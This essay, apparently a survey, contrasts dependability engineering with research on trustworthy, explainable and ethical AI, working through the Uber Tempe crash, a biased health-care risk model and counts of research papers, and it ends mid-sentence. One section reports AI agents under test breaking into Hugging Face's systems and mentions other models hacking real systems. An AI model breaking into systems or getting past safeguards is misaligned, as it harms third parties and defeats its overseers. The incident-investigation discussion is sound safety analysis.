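# The gap between AI trustworthiness, explainability and ethics research and system-level dependability engineering

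## The two traditions and their terms

Dependability engineering is concerned with whether people can justifiably rely on a whole system, which includes the computers and the operators, procedures and organisation around them. Research on trustworthy, explainable and ethical AI mostly starts from a trained model and from principles its developers should follow. The gap between the two is the missing step from a well-behaved model to a dependable hospital, court or railway that uses it.

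People on both sides have noticed the gap. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a proposal for independent certification of AI, attributes its "trust gap" partly to evaluators examining models and outputs while neglecting deployed systems that include people. On the engineering side, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is the wrong priority. Both papers argue for a remedy, so they are better treated as testimony than as proof of the gap.

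### From fault to failure

The dependability tradition has an unusually settled vocabulary. A joint committee on terminology began work in 1980, and a book with the definitions in five languages followed in 1992. The standard statement, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, appeared in 2004. It defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Someone must therefore be able to give reasons for trusting the system; good behaviour so far or the approval of its users is not enough. Because every real system sometimes fails, the paper adds a second definition to serve as a test. Under this definition, a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, but the definition does not specify who decides what is acceptable.

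The dependability taxonomy separates three words that people often use almost interchangeably. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the departure from correct service that occurs when the error reaches the user. The taxonomy predates deep learning but applies to it fairly easily. Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads chest X-rays, and the training data held almost no images from portable machines. That omission left a fault in the model, which lies dormant as long as every image comes from a fixed machine. Then a portable image arrives, the fault becomes active, and the model computes a badly wrong score, which is an error. The score falls below the threshold for a finding, so the model reports "nothing found", which is a failure.

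The model's failure may or may not cause the hospital to fail. In the taxonomy, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, and the chain starts again at that level. If a radiologist also reads every image and spots the shadow, the error stops there and the patient gets correct service. If the radiologist works down a list sorted by the model, and the image sits at the bottom until Thursday, the error may well reach the patient. The same model failure can therefore be harmless or lethal, and the two cases cannot be distinguished by measuring the model alone.

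Avižienis and colleagues divide dependability into five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is its capacity for repair and modification. They add confidentiality when the subject is security. These attributes are matters of degree, no application needs all of them equally, and some conflict. For example, availability conflicts with safety whenever the safest thing a machine can do is stop. A dependability specification therefore has to set limits on how often and how badly the system may fail, for named classes of faults, in a given environment of use.

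Engineers have four means of getting there. Fault prevention keeps defects out in the first place; in the hospital, the developers would collect portable images before training. Fault tolerance takes it for granted that some defects remain and arranges matters so that the patient still gets the right diagnosis, for instance through a second reader. Fault removal finds defects and corrects them. Fault forecasting estimates how many are left, how often they will cause trouble and with what consequences. Prevention and tolerance build the ability to deliver the service, while removal and forecasting supply the grounds for believing in that ability. Engineers often set those grounds out in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. (*Ethical Assurance* (2021) is an attempt to borrow the format for ethical claims.)

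In the most demanding fields, the grounds for trusting a system must exist before it goes into operation. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop of dependability researchers, cites civil aviation's requirement that catastrophic failure conditions have a probability of around 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. He thinks it is right to demand similarly stringent assurance for novel systems such as automated cars. He also asks how anyone can establish that a system meets such a requirement, and whether the answer should reassure the public.

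### Reliable doors, safe doors

Safety is one of five attributes in the 2004 taxonomy, and a reliable system is not necessarily safe. Suppose a specification requires train doors to open within two seconds of the driver pressing a button. Doors that do so ten million times in a row are very reliable. But if the specification doesn't also require the train to be stopped at a platform, the doors will open just as promptly at full speed, and eventually someone will fall out. Now suppose an interlock keeps the doors shut unless it can confirm that the train has stopped at a platform, but its poor sensor leaves them closed at one station in twenty. Some passengers miss their stop but nobody falls out, so these doors are unreliable but safe in normal operation.

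In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of train doors, which must not open unless the train is stopped and aligned with a platform, but must open anywhere for an evacuation. These requirements conflict when there is a fire in a tunnel.

She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Because reliability is measured against a specification and safety by actual losses, a system can be reliable but unsafe, and making it more reliable can even make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning in production, reuses this example and adds a relief valve,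 which makes a tank with thinner, less reliable walls the safer choice. Measuring the reliability of a whole plant instead of its parts does not solve the problem, since a chemical plant can turn out its product on schedule for years while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood.

Leveson belongs to a discipline called system safety. According to *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), in NASA's ASK Magazine, rigorous approaches to safety engineering mostly arose after the Second World War, and the discipline covers lost property, lost missions and environmental damage as well as death and injury. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson illustrates this by comparing firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun, its reliability and the pull on the trigger are the same,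 but the safety is different. Engineers in this school therefore begin with hazards, which are system states that lead to harm under certain environmental conditions, and trace them back to the behaviour of the parts.

The two engineering schools do not quite agree on whether the doors opening at speed counts as a failure. For Leveson, a component that meets its written requirements has not failed, however bad the result. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, so they can call this event a failure. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it matters in practice because an engineer looking for failures will tend to look for broken parts, and the doors have none.

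Leveson writes that software by itself cannot be unsafe, partly because physical harm usually takes physical energy and software releases only bits. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a refused loan or a wrongful suspicion hurts people without any physical energy. I think the claim that safety is a property of the whole system still holds on other grounds. The textbook chapter counts stress, financial loss and social polarisation as harms, and a credit model harms people only when a bank acts on its score.

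### Principles, explanations and fairness

The best-known list on the other side is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An expert group that the Commission had appointed published them in April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

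1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Most of the 2004 taxonomy would fit inside the second item, under which the group asks for systems that are resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. The first item, which calls for people who can oversee the machine, is a matter of system design too. So it would be unfair to say that the expert group forgot the system. What the seven requirements lack is a way of telling when a system has met them, because they come without failure rates, severities or classes of faults. The tool that followed in July 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, is a checklist with which developers and deployers assess themselves.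 (The EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST came later.)

The vocabulary of AI trustworthiness research is less settled than that of dependability engineering. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still takes the 2019 list as its reference, but concedes that people disagree about when an AI system counts as trustworthy and about whose judgement should settle the question. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) notes that such lists typically present their properties as things a system should have all at once. An engineer trained on the 2004 taxonomy expects attributes to conflict and drops those an application does not need. The contrast is not absolute, since Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, wants researchers to explore trade-offs, such as giving up some accuracy for a fairer model.

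Explainability research aims to give a person or an auditor an account of why a model gave an output or how the model works. This is needed because nobody writes the rules inside a deep neural network, which Wing compares to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely ever to write. She distinguishes explainability (whether a person can understand a justification of the outcome) from transparency (whether an outside observer can see how the outcome came about). The EU group adds that an explanation should suit its audience, so a radiologist and a patient may need different ones.

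It is not obvious to a dependability engineer where explainability belongs. In *A Systems Engineering Process to address Trust in Computing Systems and AI*, McDermott adapts the 2004 taxonomy to machine learning and asks whether explainability is a core attribute or only a way to reduce errors. If it only reduces errors, a low enough error rate would make it unnecessary. An ethicist can answer that someone turned down by a bank deserves reasons even if the system never errs.

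AI ethics has its own conferences, including FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Wing cites two of the field's standard cases, risk scores in American courts that are biased against Black people and recruiting tools that are biased against women. Fairness has no counterpart among the five dependability attributes, and it has no single definition. Group fairness, in the form of statistical parity, requires favourable outcomes to be equally common across groups, while individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Some reasonable definitions are incompatible with each other, so someone has to choose between them before an engineer can write a specification.

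Both traditions use the term "accountability", but with different meanings. In the 2004 taxonomy, it is a security attribute that requires the system to keep the identity of whoever performed an operation available and intact. A good audit log could meet this requirement. The EU group calls for responsibility for outcomes and accessible redress, and a log provides neither unless some institution acts on it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from AIES and FAccT, describes trustworthy AI in terms of sociotechnical systems, which include both people and technology, and says that few studies have adequately addressed how technical capabilities and social contexts interact.

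### Alignment, which also goes by "AI safety"

Alignment researchers try to make a model's behaviour conform to what its developers or users intend. They use the word "safety", as dependability engineers do, but the two fields have little else in common. Alignment research is also separate enough from AI ethics that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is about bringing those two fields together.

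A system with an aligned model can still be unsafe. The doors that opened at full speed, for example, did exactly what their developers had asked for. Conversely, a second reader or an interlock can make a system safe even when one component often goes wrong. Alignment researchers reasonably object that a capable model might find a way around the safeguard, which a faulty door sensor would never do. The 2004 taxonomy covers deliberate harm under malicious faults, but the typical culprits it describes are hackers, corrupt insiders and malicious software. Avižienis and colleagues mention HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of the unexpected emergent behaviour that might one day force them to revise their scheme.

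### The same words in two vocabularies

Part of the vocabulary has a common origin. Wing traces trustworthy AI to "trustworthy computing" and a 1999 report of the US National Academies, *Trust in Cyberspace*. Trustworthy computing came to mean reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability, and AI researchers then added properties such as fairness and explainability. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues called dependability and trustworthiness essentially equivalent in their goals, a position that would be hard to maintain today.

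| Term | Dependability and system safety | Trustworthy, explainable and ethical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Accepted dependence of one system on another | A person's decision or disposition to rely on an AI system |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences or of accidents, as a property of the whole system | One requirement on a list, beside fairness and privacy; often a property that researchers test on the model |
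| Robustness | Dependability with respect to external faults | Stable output under small changes of input; in the EU guidelines also security and a fallback plan |
| System | An entity with a boundary and an environment, which may include operators and organisations | Often the model and its outputs; in policy documents and some ethics research, the model in its social setting |

In AI research, *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury et al., 2026) distinguishes trust, the human decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify that decision. Dependability engineers define trust as accepted dependence, which may be unthinking or even unwilling. Avižienis and colleagues propose measuring it by how much the trusting party has failed to protect itself against the other's failures. By this measure, a hospital with no second reader to catch its X-ray model's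 errors trusts the model completely, even if its staff say they don't.

Robustness causes more trouble, because in machine learning it has a precise form that looks like a safety guarantee. The textbook chapter gives it as

∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, x and x′ are inputs, d measures the distance between them and ε is a small limit. The formula requires inputs that are close together to get the same prediction, so that a few stickers on a stop sign do not make the model classify it as a speed limit sign. No useful classifier satisfies this everywhere, since some inputs always lie next to a boundary between two answers. The formula does not refer to the right answer, so a model that outputs "speed limit" for every image would satisfy it. The chapter classes robustness under reliability, because it concerns how often a model makes mistakes and does not by itself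 support a safety claim about the system. The chapter nevertheless reports immense interest in robustness as a safety strategy, often to the exclusion of any broader safety considerations.

The word "system" matters most. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, put "What is the system?" first among the four questions they ask of AI safety frameworks. Wing's paper shows in two lines of notation how the answer can shift. In formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design has some property, the task for a system that interacts with its surroundings reads

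E, M ⊨ P

which means that M, in the environment E, satisfies the property P. M might be a self-driving car, E the traffic, roads and pedestrians, and P safety. To verify a machine-learned model, Wing rewrites the task as

D, M ⊨ P

where M is now the model alone and D is the data, both the data at hand and the unseen data on which the model will have to work. The change is reasonable, since a model's behaviour depends on data in a way that a conventional program's does not. But the pedestrians are now present only as far as the data describe them, and the brakes and the driver have dropped out of M. Wing is aware of this, and she leaves it as a research question how a property that someone has verified for a component "lifts" to the system as a whole.

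## How accidents arise when the parts pass their tests

Wing's question of how a component's property carries over to the whole system is easiest to see after something has gone wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's own data.

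The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, although its software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. Her death also depended on the system's rules for tracking objects and for braking, an operator who was looking at her phone, and a company where nobody worked only on safety.

### Tempe, second by second

The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. From then on, the software kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of her path.

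| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
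| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The investigators did not ask whether the usual AI assessment tools would have caught any of this, so we have to infer the answers from their account.

An accuracy test was most likely to catch the misclassifications. With enough examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads, it would probably have shown that the classifier did badly on them. But such people are rare in traffic, so the average accuracy over all road users would hardly change even if the classifier got every one of them wrong. An explanation tool could have shown which sensor readings suggested a vehicle, but only if someone had already chosen that case to examine. A developer filling in an ethics checklist would have had to say whether the system was accurate, and could have answered with the average.

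The lost track is a different kind of fault. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and discarded its record of where she had been. Without earlier positions it could not work out her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. Once a classification had lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. She was crossing the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the car hit her.

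A test that scores classifications one at a time would count all this as a handful of wrong answers. It wouldn't show that each change of answer deleted the tracking history, because the rule that did so was in the code between the classifier and the path predictor. An explanation of the classifier would miss the rule for the same reason, although tracing the whole chain of software might have led an engineer to it. A checklist wouldn't be detailed enough to reveal it. The obvious way to find the fault was to simulate the whole car meeting a pedestrian in the middle of a block. Uber did this after the crash, with newer software that kept the history and allowed for jaywalking. In that simulation, the car identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because Uber ran the simulation itself, the result is better evidence that the fault could have been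 found than that the new car was safe.

The old software was not designed to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. One part of the company was preparing operators for a hazard that another part had left out of the software, and testing either the training or the software alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

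### Brakes that waited for a person

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or a more sudden change in braking than the system allowed. In such a situation the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

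Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms would have made the car brake violently and unnecessarily. None of the three tools is good at finding a problem like this, because the software did what its designers had specified. Poor accuracy figures might have encouraged Uber to add the delay, since a high rate of false alarms is a reason to distrust the alarms. An explanation tool would have correctly identified the rule as the reason the car did not brake.

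The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could have guarded against errors in Uber's software. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way of choosing between two commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber and Volvo solved them after the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

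A checklist could at least have led Uber to consider the subject. The EU's list, published a year after the crash, includes the need for a fallback plan. Uber already had a plan, which was for the operator to take over.

### The operator and the company

The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

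Accuracy tests don't measure whether the operator is paying attention, and a more accurate system could have made her less attentive. The investigators cite research that found people are worse at noticing failures in automation that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. An explanation on the screen might have helped her, or it might have given her another reason to look away from the road. The car would probably have passed the human oversight item on an ethics checklist, because it had a trained operator, a ban on phones and a camera pointing at her face.

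About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events, and smaller crews allowed the company to run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and log events. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage, and mostly did so after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber therefore had evidence before the crash that the operator, its last line of defence, was unreliable.

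At the time, Uber's self-driving division had a list of core values but no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. Of the three tools, an ethics checklist would have been the most likely to help here, because an honest answer to "who is accountable for safety?" would have exposed the gap. But if the checklist had covered only whether policies existed, the company could have pointed to its policies on phones, drug tests and working hours, some of which it applied only sporadically.

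US federal guidance from 2017 offered something close to a checklist, listing 12 safety elements and inviting developers to publish a voluntary self-assessment. Uber published its own in November 2018, eight months after the crash. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory and having the regulator evaluate them, which suggests that it saw little value in assessments that only the company checks.

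### Cost in place of need

One could argue that a good enough model would have prevented the Tempe crash, because it involved a misclassification. That is harder to argue about a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates two classes.) The model helped decide which high-risk patients in the United States should receive care, and it used each patient's health-care costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs.

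Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $8,000 of treatment a year and the other, who has trouble getting to a doctor, receives $5,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the first patient above the second. It would pass an accuracy test, because the test compares predictions with costs. An explanation tool would show that past spending weighs heavily in the score, as expected for a model of costs. The model could even pass a fairness test that only checked whether predicted costs matched actual costs in each group. A test that compared equally ill patients would find the problem, but the testers would need a separate measure of illness, and the developers had used cost in place of one.

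Telling the developers to think about bias would not have been enough either. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it. The fault was already in the requirements before there was any model to test. Engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation, which is checking that it serves its intended purpose. This model could pass verification and fail validation. The case resembles the train doors that open promptly at full speed, except that the people harmed never learn that a computer ranked them too low.

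### Six lessons from other industries

Kroll and colleagues think such failures have organisational causes that other industries have known about for decades. They draw six lessons, and the table gives one accident for each.

| Lesson | Accident | What happened | Version in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Space shuttle *Challenger* | A few engineers warned against a cold-weather launch, but NASA and its contractor went ahead | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
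| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing justified a new subsystem by its record in a military aircraft, and pilots did not learn of key differences | Targets reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Submarine USS *Scorpion* | The US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return the boat to service sooner | Companies ship trial versions as infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | A stress test revealed the danger of rising interest rates, and the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model | Companies sideline research on harms |
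| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Chernobyl | Investigators found dangerous interactions between parts that worked as their designers had imagined | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models |
| Kicking the can | Uber crash in Tempe | Responsibility fell on the operator | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Chernobyl is a debatable choice for the fifth lesson. Kroll and colleagues mention poorly recorded changes to the control rods and design flaws that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored, so it is hard to argue that every part was sound. All the examples are also disasters chosen after the event. Many organisations presumably rush their staff and reward growth for years without a catastrophe, and we can't tell from a list of accidents how much these habits raise the risk. The lessons are more useful as questions to ask about a company than as a way to predict which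 one will have an accident.

Uber's division fits several of them. Its failure to build what was known about jaywalkers into the software is a case of poor risk perception, and incentives seem to have driven its decision to run more cars with one operator in each.

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a safety culture as a component, which is a reason not to turn the six lessons into six remedies. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system they could install. Even where the culture allows a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, the decision stands only if the airline has already agreed to accept the cost of a delay. Similarly, experiments with an appointed devil's advocate have found limited effects when the rest of the team knows that the dissent is only a procedure.

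The NTSB advised Uber to complete a "safety management system" with four parts (policy, risk management, assurance and promotion). After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department, put an aviation safety specialist in charge of operational safety and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. A company can decide to introduce all of these measures, but that doesn't guarantee that a manager will grant a request to halt testing in the week before a deadline.

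The warning has limits, however, because one of the paper's own examples is a rule that companies can write down. Large internet companies practise "site reliability engineering", in which managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. When a service has used up this "error budget", new features have to wait. Executives can usually override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues argue that this works because leaders commit themselves before the pressure arrives. They add that leaders will more readily make such a commitment for uptime, which companies want anyway, than for harms that fall on other people.

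### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car is the part that folds up in a collision to protect the passengers. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for the failure of a larger automated system in which they had only limited control. In Tempe, on this view, it was the operator, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide. (Kroll and colleagues, who apply the idea to the crash, call the victim a bicyclist, but she was on foot.)

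The operator was partly at fault. She broke a rule that she knew, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The agency put her inattention first in its statement of probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Elish's idea still applies when the operator is at fault, because it draws attention to the people who designed a system in which one person's attention was the only remaining safeguard, even though research had consistently found that humans are very poor at monitoring automation.

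Elish also discusses the loss of Air France flight 447, for which the pilots were mostly blamed. She argues that the main causes lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certificate covers. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way covered by its certification, so by elimination the fault seemed to be human. If this is right, testing components one at a time misses some accidents and also influences who is blamed for them, since the operator is usually the only part without a certificate. Kroll and colleagues expect the same in hospitals, where a chatbot might recommend a dangerous medicine and the nurse who was supposed to check its advice would be blamed.

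### Investigation without blame

Accident investigators have a partial remedy. Under its regulations, the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. This presumably makes it easier for companies to be candid, although the operator in the Tempe case still faced a criminal charge. The NTSB is also independent of the regulators. In the Tempe case it criticised the federal road safety agency and the state of Arizona as well as Uber, and made recommendations to all three, though it can't compel anyone to follow them.

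Investigators also need records. Uber's cars stored a detailed log of what the software detected and planned, and the company gave the NTSB a playback of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that engineers may have to treat logging as a critical function for this reason. They cite Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, whose failures were very hard to prove.

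AI companies had a chance to try something similar in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August, one of 37 pages and the other of 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The shorter one, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, came from the company's own investigation. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

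Three outsiders wrote the longer report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July (METR, 2026). OpenAI invited them back twice in August, the second time to give them a more comprehensive set of transcripts after they had noted gaps. OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

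Their subject was what the agents did and why. The organisational causes come mainly from OpenAI and from press accounts of its report:

- The behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company judged the breach to be as much a failure of alignment as of security.
- Teams at OpenAI failed to raise the alarm over agent activity that they observed in late May, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*.
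- OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

This is closer to the first of the six lessons than to the fourth, because information about a risk did not lead to action in time, but these accounts don't show that anyone suppressed it. To find out why nobody raised the alarm, an investigator would have to interview the teams and their managers about what happened in May. Wijk and colleagues covered only the period from 26 June, so the main source on this question is OpenAI, which is also the party under investigation.

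The NTSB had far more freedom than OpenAI's outside investigators. It could ask why Uber had removed the second operator and check the operator's statements against the car's data and her phone's streaming records. OpenAI decided when to invite its investigators and which data to share. This lighter arrangement was much faster, however. The outside report on Hugging Face appeared about six weeks after the incident, while the NTSB took 20 months over Tempe, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model under investigation several times.

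Before the August reports appeared, METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would mainly ask which "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Those are good questions about a component, but the Tempe investigation suggests also asking about staffing, warnings and the authority to stop a test. Investigators would have plenty of cases to examine, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

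All of this depends on somebody noticing an event. The crash in Tempe brought the police within minutes, and the break-in at Hugging Face had a victim that could report it. The health-care algorithm produced no such event, because patients who missed out on extra care had no way of knowing that equally ill patients had received it. An agency that waits for accidents would have had no reason to investigate. Researchers found the pattern by studying many patients together.

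## Evidence for the gap and the reasons for it

The Tempe crash and the health-care algorithm are only two cases, and anyone looking for such failures will find some, so they can't show whether AI researchers generally study only the model and not the whole system. Several groups have counted papers to find out. None of them counted exactly the right thing, but together their counts give a fair idea of where the gap lies.

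### Nearly 800 measures of ethics

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures that computing researchers have proposed for checking whether an AI system follows ethical principles. They screened 1,618 papers, most of them from January 2017 to August 2023, and kept 257, which contained 791 measures. They recorded which part of the system each measure examines.

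| Part of the system | Measures | Share of all 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some measures examine several parts. A typical measure is disparate impact, which compares how often two social groups get a favourable outcome, such as a loan. Fairness accounts for 367 of the measures, and 321 of those examine the model or its output. Few measures examine the full system, and most of those are about sustainability, such as measures of the total energy a system consumes.

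An engineer would also want to know at what value a measure signals danger. Only 213 of the measures (26.9 percent) came with an explicit criterion, and few of their source papers discussed where the threshold should lie. Some practitioners use the rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most advantaged group's. Other criteria, such as the requirement that good explanations be "sparse", leave whoever applies them to choose the threshold.

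Every measure in the dataset is listed with a hazard and a harm, but the reviewers assigned these themselves and admit to some subjectivity, so it is harder to say how many of the measures connect to either. For example, one measure is the share of a language model's completions that contain offensive content. The corresponding hazard is that users will see such content, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone did or how it affected them. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. None of the papers discussed how to use its measure for long-term monitoring.

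The review probably makes the gap look wider than it is. It left out "embodied" AI, such as robots and cars, where much of the engineering work on AI safety takes place. It also covered only measures, which excluded ethics researchers' separate tradition of largely qualitative impact assessments that do consider the context of use. The reviewers also began from Leveson's view of safety, so they were already inclined to see a problem.

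Engineers also test components, and a component test is often the best way to find the cause of a known problem, so the large share of model measures is not a serious concern in itself. It is more worrying that nobody had traced a component score through to its effect on a person.

### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They used the keywords to classify papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and linked co-authors in a network. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group.

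That is well above chance. The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, so only about half of their collaborations would have been within the same camp if they had chosen partners regardless of camp.

But the other 2,328 authors, slightly more than half, had written on both subjects, and it is unclear how Roytburg and Miller counted them in the headline figure. They presumably left these mixed authors out or assigned each to one side, because the rates for each camp (73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics) combine to give exactly 83.1 percent if the network has only two groups. Either way, the figure understates how many people work across the divide.

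Roytburg and Miller's evidence only weakly supports their claim that contact between the safety and ethics camps depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same authors still lay on 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration exists because a few people write with many others, whatever the subject.

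The bigger limitation is that this study measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, using "safety" roughly as alignment researchers do. The 12 venues were four machine learning conferences, five language processing conferences, and three specialist ones (AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). They did not include DSN, the main conference on dependable systems and networks, or SAFECOMP, the conference on computer safety, reliability and security. The 83.1 percent figure therefore does not measure the gap between AI research and dependability engineering.

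Other surveys also omit system-level dependability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten venues, none of which is a dependability venue. *AI safety* (2020), an early statistical overview of the field, searched eleven areas, from AI policy to reward hacking, but not system-level dependability. People who map AI safety research do not think to look at a computer safety conference, which is a small piece of evidence for the gap.

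### The nearest count that includes SAFECOMP

A short search found no count of papers that covers DSN or SAFECOMP together with FAccT or AIES, though one may exist. The closest is in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021), by Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, who work on safety-critical software. They suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into dangerous machines much faster than they were checking the results. To test this, they searched safety, software engineering and machine learning venues for papers from 2015 to 2020 and found 140. The table shows how many dealt with each of three subjects.

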